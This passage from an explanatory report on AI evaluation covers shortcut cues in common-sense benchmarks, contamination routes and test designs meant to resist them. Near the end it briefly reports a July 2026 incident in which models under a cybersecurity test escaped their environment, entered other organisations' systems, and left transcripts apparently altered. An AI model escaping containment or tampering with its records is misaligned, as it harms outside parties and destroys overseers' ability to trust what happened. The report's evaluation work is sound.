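2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions each, and have them predict the answers to the other questions from the numbers alone.
3. Find the questions for which at least 75% of the predictions were right, and remove up to 500 of the most predictable.
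4. Repeat until a round removes fewer than 500.

The filter caught patterns that people would easily miss. In one pair that it removed, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). "Weak" and "beginner" both sound negative, so a program can match them without knowing anything about climbing. In a pair that it kept, Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the question was who had less time to get ready for school. On the 12,282 questions that remained, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

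The gap closed quickly. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* notes that another system from the same research group reached 91.28% a year later but had not necessarily made real progress in common sense.

Filtering had also weakened the test, because AfLite often removed only one sentence of a pair. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions had no partner, so they lost the protection that pairing gave the original challenge. Some of the others were badly written. In one, the test-taker must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the sentence already describes a waiter who couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths.

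HellaSwag tests common sense by asking what is likely to happen next. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *HellaSwag* (2019), after Google's language model BERT had nearly matched people on an earlier test, SWAG. Each SWAG question gives a video caption and four possible continuations, one real and three written by a language model. BERT scored 86.7%. When the researchers removed the caption and trained BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had apparently learned to recognise the style of machine-written endings.

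For HellaSwag, a stronger language model wrote the wrong endings, and BERT classified endings as real or machine-written. The researchers replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily and repeated the process until its accuracy stopped falling. People then removed wrong endings that sounded realistic. On the final test, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

Both filters depended on the models available in 2019, so they could remove the shortcuts those models used, but a later model might use others.

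### HellaSwag without the questions

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, repeated the experiment of hiding the question, using HellaSwag and newer models. On average, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same without the question. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text.

Bad endings probably explain much of this. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and checked a sample of its labels against human judgments. Gemini flagged utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions. One ending, which anyone can rule out without reading the question, recommends changing a car seat to "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Gemini also labelled 8.0% of the questions as having more than one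 correct ending.

The 68% figure doesn't mean that models answered 68% of the questions correctly without seeing them, since it includes wrong answers that stayed the same. A model may also use the question when it is there and still reach the answer it would have given without it. Accuracy with and without the question is easier to interpret. The researchers measured this for Google's Gemma 3 12B on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two tests of physical common sense:

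| Test | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |

On HellaSwag, the model scored about 54 points above chance, and it could get about 40 of those points by reading only the endings. PIQA, which asks how to use everyday objects, has much the same problem. Global PIQA is a newer, manually corrected version in many languages, but Gemma could still answer most of the English items without seeing the questions. WinoGrande passes the check, but this was almost guaranteed because its answer options are single words that reveal nothing without the sentence.

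Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason that predictions stayed the same when the question was removed. Memorising the official answers would not explain repeated mistakes, yet one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, chose the same wrong answer with and without the question in 26% of cases. Predictions were also no more likely to stay the same when the HellaSwag training set contained a very similar question. Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination in models with undisclosed training data.

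### What the scores predicted for 23 models

A flawed test could still be useful if models that did well on it also did well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans tested this in August 2026 with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used the original and revised versions of WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, which covers people's motives and reactions. The revised HellaSwag keeps about 1,500 of the 10,000 questions, and the revised WinoGrande, called WinoWhat, rewords the sentences. As controls, they included tests of grammar, of mathematics and logic, and of difficult science questions.

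For most of the tests, revision hardly changed the ranking of the models. The exception was WinoWhat, the revision of WinoGrande, which also predicted other results less well than the original. WinoGrande scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with results on a task about people's mistaken beliefs, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat. None of the other revisions reliably improved prediction. Cleaning up a test may still be worthwhile, since fewer questions will then have two right answers, but the new scores don't necessarily measure common sense any better.

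The main question was whether the common-sense scores could predict results on eight other tasks. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five of the six families of AI models and used it to predict results for the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. They compared predictions from model size and the control tests with predictions that also used the common-sense scores. The table shows how well the second kind worked, by ordinary accuracy and by a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight:

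| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Useful prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | Follow what a mistaken person believes | 192 | Yes, on both measures |
| TRIP | Keep track of physical events | 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | Spot what a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Weak, on both measures |
| Implicature | Infer what a speaker implies | 121 | On one measure only |
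| Indirect Requests | Recognise a hint as a request | 64 | On one measure only |
| TimeDial | Choose a plausible time in a dialogue | 60 | Yes, but tested on one measure |
| CEI | Work out a speaker's feelings | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | Identify kinds of sarcasm | 100 | No |

The researchers measure prediction quality with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. For accuracy on False Beliefs, size and control tests alone gave an $R^2$ of about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average. Adding the common-sense scores raised it to 0.48, and raised $R^2$ on TRIP from 0.04 to 0.45. Even with these improvements, more than half of the variation between models remained unexplained.

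The scores would also have been a poor guide for choosing a model. On average, a model's rank shifted by about six places between a common-sense test and one of the eight tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, 23 models would shift by an average of 7.7 places. The three best models on a test and the three best on a task typically had about one model in common.

A general factor could explain even the successful predictions. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and the control tests, no individual correlation was statistically significant. But 23 models are too few to separate so many influences, so this result doesn't rule out a connection.

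Task format may also have affected the results. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because, as in the benchmarks, the model has to pick the version that fits the story. In CEI, SARC7, Implicature and Presupposition, it has to choose from the same few labels every time. Some models, such as those in the Pythia and OPT families, had no training in following instructions and may have handled labels badly regardless of how well they understood the text.

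The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the much stronger reasoning models of 2026. The researchers also compared the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers, without letting them work through problems in writing. Some tasks had very few items. CEI has only 31, so a model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score 41% or 59% by chance, which makes any ranking on that task unreliable.

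### Trick questions and easy questions

The newest models have nearly caught up with people on trick questions too. The gap was large at first on SimpleBench, a set of such questions about space, time and social situations. Philip claimed in *Simple Bench* that English speakers could score over 90%, while leading models scored less than 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By late 2025, the SimpleBench leaderboard listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%, and the website has since listed Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%.

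The human score on the site is 83.7%, well below the original claim. It comes from nine people, who answered only some of the 213 questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Claude Fable scored 1.8 points lower, a difference of about four questions on the whole test. Nine people are too few to establish whether the average person still scores higher than the model.

Testers can easily overestimate human performance when they assume a question is simple. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements. It argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both struggled with questions that invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal words.

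The SimpleBench questions are private, according to Philip, which makes it unlikely that models memorised the answers. But developers can still train their models on other trick questions. The test also helps the model by always including the right answer among the six options and by telling it, in the standard prompt that Epoch AI reproduces, to "always pick the most realistic answer". People who ask for everyday advice don't usually add that reminder.

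That help may matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues gave models impossible requests with no warning and no list of options, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined only about half of them. Neither model is Claude Fable, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model may be much better at avoiding a trap when it knows it is taking a test.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), another test of questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, come in groups of four variations on a theme. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got every prompt right in only 85.8% of the groups. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that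 the best of the five, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of the groups.

Most of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who needs a system to work every time. It is less useful as a measure of common sense, because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, and miscounting mugs doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of what steam is.

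### Common sense or familiarity with the format

Familiarity with a test can raise scores. Zellers and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained on SWAG on HellaSwag, which uses the same kind of task. It scored 34.6%, not far above guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers had chosen HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar evidence for more recent models, whose lead on HellaSwag appeared only when the prompt listed the options.

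Familiarity can't easily explain everything, though. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt. A model can't get that score from the answer options alone, so it must be using the sentence. It may be using word patterns that no filter has caught. Still, patterns that give the right answer for thousands of new situations are at least part of what people mean by common sense.

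A high score today therefore probably reflects both, in proportions that depend on the test. On HellaSwag and PIQA, a model can earn most of its score by rejecting bad answers, so a high score is weak evidence of common sense. WinoGrande and SimpleBench provide better evidence that a model can apply everyday knowledge when a question calls for it. Neither tests whether a model will notice an unstated problem by itself, as the models that recommended walking to the car wash failed to do.

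A more convincing study would repeat the work of Gevers and Daelemans with current reasoning models and larger sets of tasks. It would check whether SimpleBench scores predict how often a model spots an impossible request in ordinary conversation, and whether they predict this better than mathematics scores do. Until then, a company that wants a model to understand customers' hints would learn more from testing it on a few hundred real hints than from its HellaSwag score.

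## Test designs that resist contamination

A model can get an answer from the test item itself (direct contamination), the item's source (derivative), later events that settled the answer (temporal), many similar items (distributional) or a search during the test (acquired). No known design blocks all five routes, and the designs that protect best tend to be the hardest to repeat.

### Marker strings and encrypted files

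The easiest protection to add is a marker string, a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in every file of test items. Developers can then delete any document containing the code before they train a model. Outsiders can also use the code to detect contamination, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on one of those files. But the method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when somebody copies a question into a forum post without the code.

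Creators can also encrypt the test file and publish the password beside it. People can still open the file easily, but programs that collect web text generally don't decrypt it. This too protects only against accidental, direct contamination, and only until somebody reposts the decrypted questions.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it turns each token into lists of numbers, and it needs only some of those numbers to start writing an answer. Benchmark creators would publish these numbers and the correct answer, but not the question's wording. Standard training needs the tokens themselves, so it wouldn't work on the published numbers.

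The numbers come from one model, so a tester would have to translate them for any other model. A poor translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. The scheme also looks reversible in its basic form. Some of the published numbers depend only on a single token and its position, so anyone with a copy of the original model could run every token in its vocabulary through the model and use the results to recover the question token by token. That would have to be deliberate, so the scheme could still prevent careless leaks.

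### Private test sets

A private test set prevents direct contamination as long as nobody leaks it, but testing a commercial model can itself leak the questions, because the organiser usually has to send them to the company's servers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, therefore suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model. Under that rule, a private test of commercial models can be used for only one round. The rule is probably too strict when a company has promised not to keep the questions, but outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise.

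Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes independent verification harder. Researchers found the implausible endings in HellaSwag because they could read the questions. If a private test has similar faults, only its owners can find them.

### Whether private tests last longer

If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks saturate, private tests should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the best model, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, and calculated

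$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. It was 0.7 or more, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

This is very weak evidence about secrecy, because only four of the benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so a random group of four would contain no saturated ones about 7% of the time. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance.

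Saturation is also different from contamination. Models can reach the ceiling of a private test by getting better at the task, so private tests could saturate as fast as public ones even if secrecy prevented every leak. And if a test leaked to only one developer, its model might pull ahead of the others, which would make the benchmark look less saturated. The study does support a more modest warning that keeping a test private will not keep it useful indefinitely.

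The index also depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. The last column below recalculates the index with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between best and fifth-best model | Published index | Index with all items |
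|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative themselves. The order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the claim that some are more saturated than others.

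The study's strongest predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of items. The link with size partly results from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The effect of age was modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

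### Regularly refreshed questions

LiveBench regularly replaces its questions and bases new ones on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records their release dates, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ended. This prevents direct and temporal contamination for that model, and derivative contamination too if the source material is equally recent. However, the next model may well have trained on the same questions. New contest problems also resemble old ones, and an agent with web access may find published solutions.

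Al-Lawati and colleagues note that refreshing a test takes a lot of work and makes results hard to compare over time. To separate progress from a change in difficulty, testers also have to run an older model on the new questions, and that model may no longer be available.

New questions don't guarantee that a test will separate the best models. On LiveBench, the top five models scored about 79%, well short of 100%, and were within 1.1 points of each other. Developers who use similar methods may have produced models of similar ability, so the close scores aren't evidence that the questions leaked.

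### Items generated from templates

A template is a question with blanks for a program to fill in. For example, a shop sells pens at one price and notebooks at another, and the model has to work out the cost of a certain number of each. With 20 possible values for each of the four numbers, this template produces 160,000 questions. A tester can generate a new set for every test, so the old ones don't need to stay secret.

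However, a model that has learned to multiply twice and add can answer all 160,000. Contamination through training on similar items is still possible, and a developer who has the generating program can produce unlimited practice material. Angulo and colleagues still recommend publishing the program, because outsiders can then create new items and repeat the test. That benefit outweighs the risk if the claim is only that the model can do this kind of sum. For a broader claim, giving every model equal practice before the test would at least make the comparison fairer. Templates made no clear difference to saturation among the 60 benchmarks.

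Generated data can also contain accidental clues. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on the competition platform Kaggle in which teams had to find artificial "alien" signals added to real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers matched the average and spread of the signals to the background, but their program stored the signals with less numerical precision, and this minute difference was enough to reveal them.

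### Timed competitions

In a competition, the organiser releases a new task, and many teams attempt it before a deadline under the same scoring rule. Nobody can train on the task beforehand unless something leaks. Sculley and colleagues, who all worked at Kaggle, want the field to treat competitions as its gold standard, partly because organisers have long experience of people trying to cheat.

Their own examples show that contests can leak information about the test data. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the test data. In the contest on alien signals, the organisers had processed the files one category at a time, so each file's timestamp revealed its category. But a crowd of competitors is good at finding such mistakes, which might go unnoticed for years in an ordinary benchmark.

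A competition can't be repeated on equal terms because its task becomes public, so Sculley and colleagues propose repeating the process with new tasks. The International Mathematical Olympiad already works this way, with six new problems every year. The Decoder reported that in 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six under competition conditions, scoring 35 of 42 points, with three former winners grading its proofs. Decades of past Olympiad problems were still available as training data.

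A deadline also can't stop a laboratory's staff from helping its model. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which allowed one week to solve ten research problems from their own unpublished work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The rules forbade mathematical help from people. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* argues that OpenAI's staff broke this rule by sometimes suggesting that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. The proofs were also difficult to mark. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the ten were probably correct, but that a sixth, which the company had initially thought correct, was wrong.

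### Paid work judged by people

Some tasks have no single right answer to leak. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judged whether each result was at least as good as a human professional's, and the score is the share that passed. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, at a high-effort setting, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

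If the professional's work had leaked, an agent could cheat by reproducing it, but a whole finished project is much harder to memorise than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Developers can also train on similar projects, but that matters only if somebody uses the score as evidence of something broader than the agent's ability to do freelance work.

Human judgment is slow and expensive, which limits the number of projects a tester can use. A score of 41.3% on 200 projects, for example, would have a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, though the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance. Judges may also favour work that looks polished, just as visitors to Chatbot Arena may favour a chatty style. And a client can't simply hand over 41.3% of its projects, because somebody still has to check which results are good enough.

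### Problems nobody has solved

A model that produces the first proof of a theorem can't have copied it, because no earlier proof existed. Its training data may have included useful partial results, but mathematicians build on those too. Testers still have to search the literature, since someone may have solved a supposedly open problem in an obscure paper. They also have to make sure that nobody gave the model the main idea.

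In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Each of the 372 results either solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), which leaves little room for human hints.

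The model therefore succeeded, at least in part, on about 9% of the problems. The same 372 results would have been 93% of 400 problems, or less than 1% of 40,000. The number attempted also affects the cost per proof. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026, it put the cost of each at less than \$2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent \$2,000 on without solving them. If nine attempts had failed for every success, each proof would really have cost close to \$20,000.

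OpenAI did publish statistics on the attempts for the October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the failed attempts used as much, the total including failures is about 32 hours per result. The 9% success rate applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose. If it chose problems that the model seemed likely to solve, the model would do worse on open problems in general.

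Answers to unsolved problems take a lot of work to mark. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% of the papers came with such code, so mathematicians have to read the rest.

Mathematicians also disagree with OpenAI about whether to run such tests. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how laboratories should publish AI results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group stresses human understanding and asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI drew on the group's advice about publication but considers it important to keep testing its internal models. Each success also uses up a problem, because later models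 can learn from the published proof.

A new proof is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but mathematics differs from most work in two ways. The problem statement fully specifies the goal, and software can check a formal proof, so a model can practise on vast numbers of problems without a human marker. A client's request for a "friendly" logo doesn't fully specify the goal, and software can't check the result as it can a formal proof. The ten proofs in August came from an internal version of Astra, on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least ten years. GPT-6 Astra, the released model, matched a professional on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The two versions may differ, but ability in research-level mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary commissions.

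### Disclosing how a test was run

Since every design leaves some route open, readers need to know what the testers did about each one. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany every published score:

- **Results by group:** the number of items, score and interval for each kind of item.
- **Elicitation:** the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the testers combined them.
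- **Contamination:** what the testers did about each of the five routes.
- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate fresh items.

Testers may answer "unknown", which is often the only honest answer when a developer keeps its training data secret. In an example about clinical genomics, the testers controlled direct contamination by withholding the answers and adding a marker string. They had not controlled derivative contamination, because the questions came from published case reports. For temporal contamination they answered "unknown", because they couldn't verify when the models' training data ended.

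The testers in that example had switched off the network and read the transcripts, which record what the model did during the test. Angulo and colleagues still rate acquired contamination as "unknown" because nobody had monitored whether the model stayed inside its test environment. An incident in July 2026 explains their caution. During a cybersecurity test with deliberately relaxed safeguards, models broke out of their environment and into other organisations' systems, and investigators found altered transcripts. Transcripts are good evidence of an ordinary web search, but a model that has escaped may have tampered with them.

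Few documents meet this standard. Of the 38 that Angulo and colleagues assessed, 92% mentioned elicitation, but only 13% gave all the required details. Thirty-nine percent reported full results by group, and none addressed all five routes. The form makes omissions easy to see, but it can't stop a tester from lying.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, ask testers to publish the result for every item. If the success rate on one question jumps from 30% to 90% between two generations of models while rates on similar questions barely change, that question has probably leaked. An average over 1,000 items would hide the jump. Testers could do this for private tests too by publishing results by item number, without the wording, but readers then couldn't judge whether a question was sound.

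### A profile in place of one number

Suppose a law firm tests a model on 1,000 questions about contracts, and the model answers 785 correctly. A conventional report would give a score of 78.5%, perhaps with an interval of 76.0% to 81.0%. A profile of the same results might look like this:

| Questions | Items | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common clauses, from a public benchmark | 400 | 368 | 92% | 89–95% |
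| Common clauses, newly written | 300 | 246 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Rare clauses, newly written | 100 | 61 | 61% | 51–71% |
| Contract doesn't contain the answer | 200 | 110 | 55% | 48–62% |

The report would add that the model had one attempt at each question and no web access, name the harness and its version, and state the computing budget. It would list direct contamination as "unknown" for the public questions and "controlled" for the others, because lawyers wrote those from the firm's unpublished contracts and ran them on a copy of the model on the firm's computers. Distributional contamination would be "unknown" for all the questions, because nobody tested altered versions of them. The report would state how many transcripts somebody had read and what they found.

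The model scored 10 points higher on public questions about common clauses than on new ones (95% interval about 5 to 15 points). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may be harder. The firm could check this by testing a model older than the benchmark.

The overall score depends on the mix of questions. If the firm had used 400 questions about rare clauses and 100 public ones, and the model's accuracy on each kind had stayed the same, the total would have been 69.2% instead of 78.5%. The last row probably matters most for a decision about using the model. When a contract didn't contain the answer, the model failed to recognise this 45% of the time, so a lawyer would have to check its answers against the contract.
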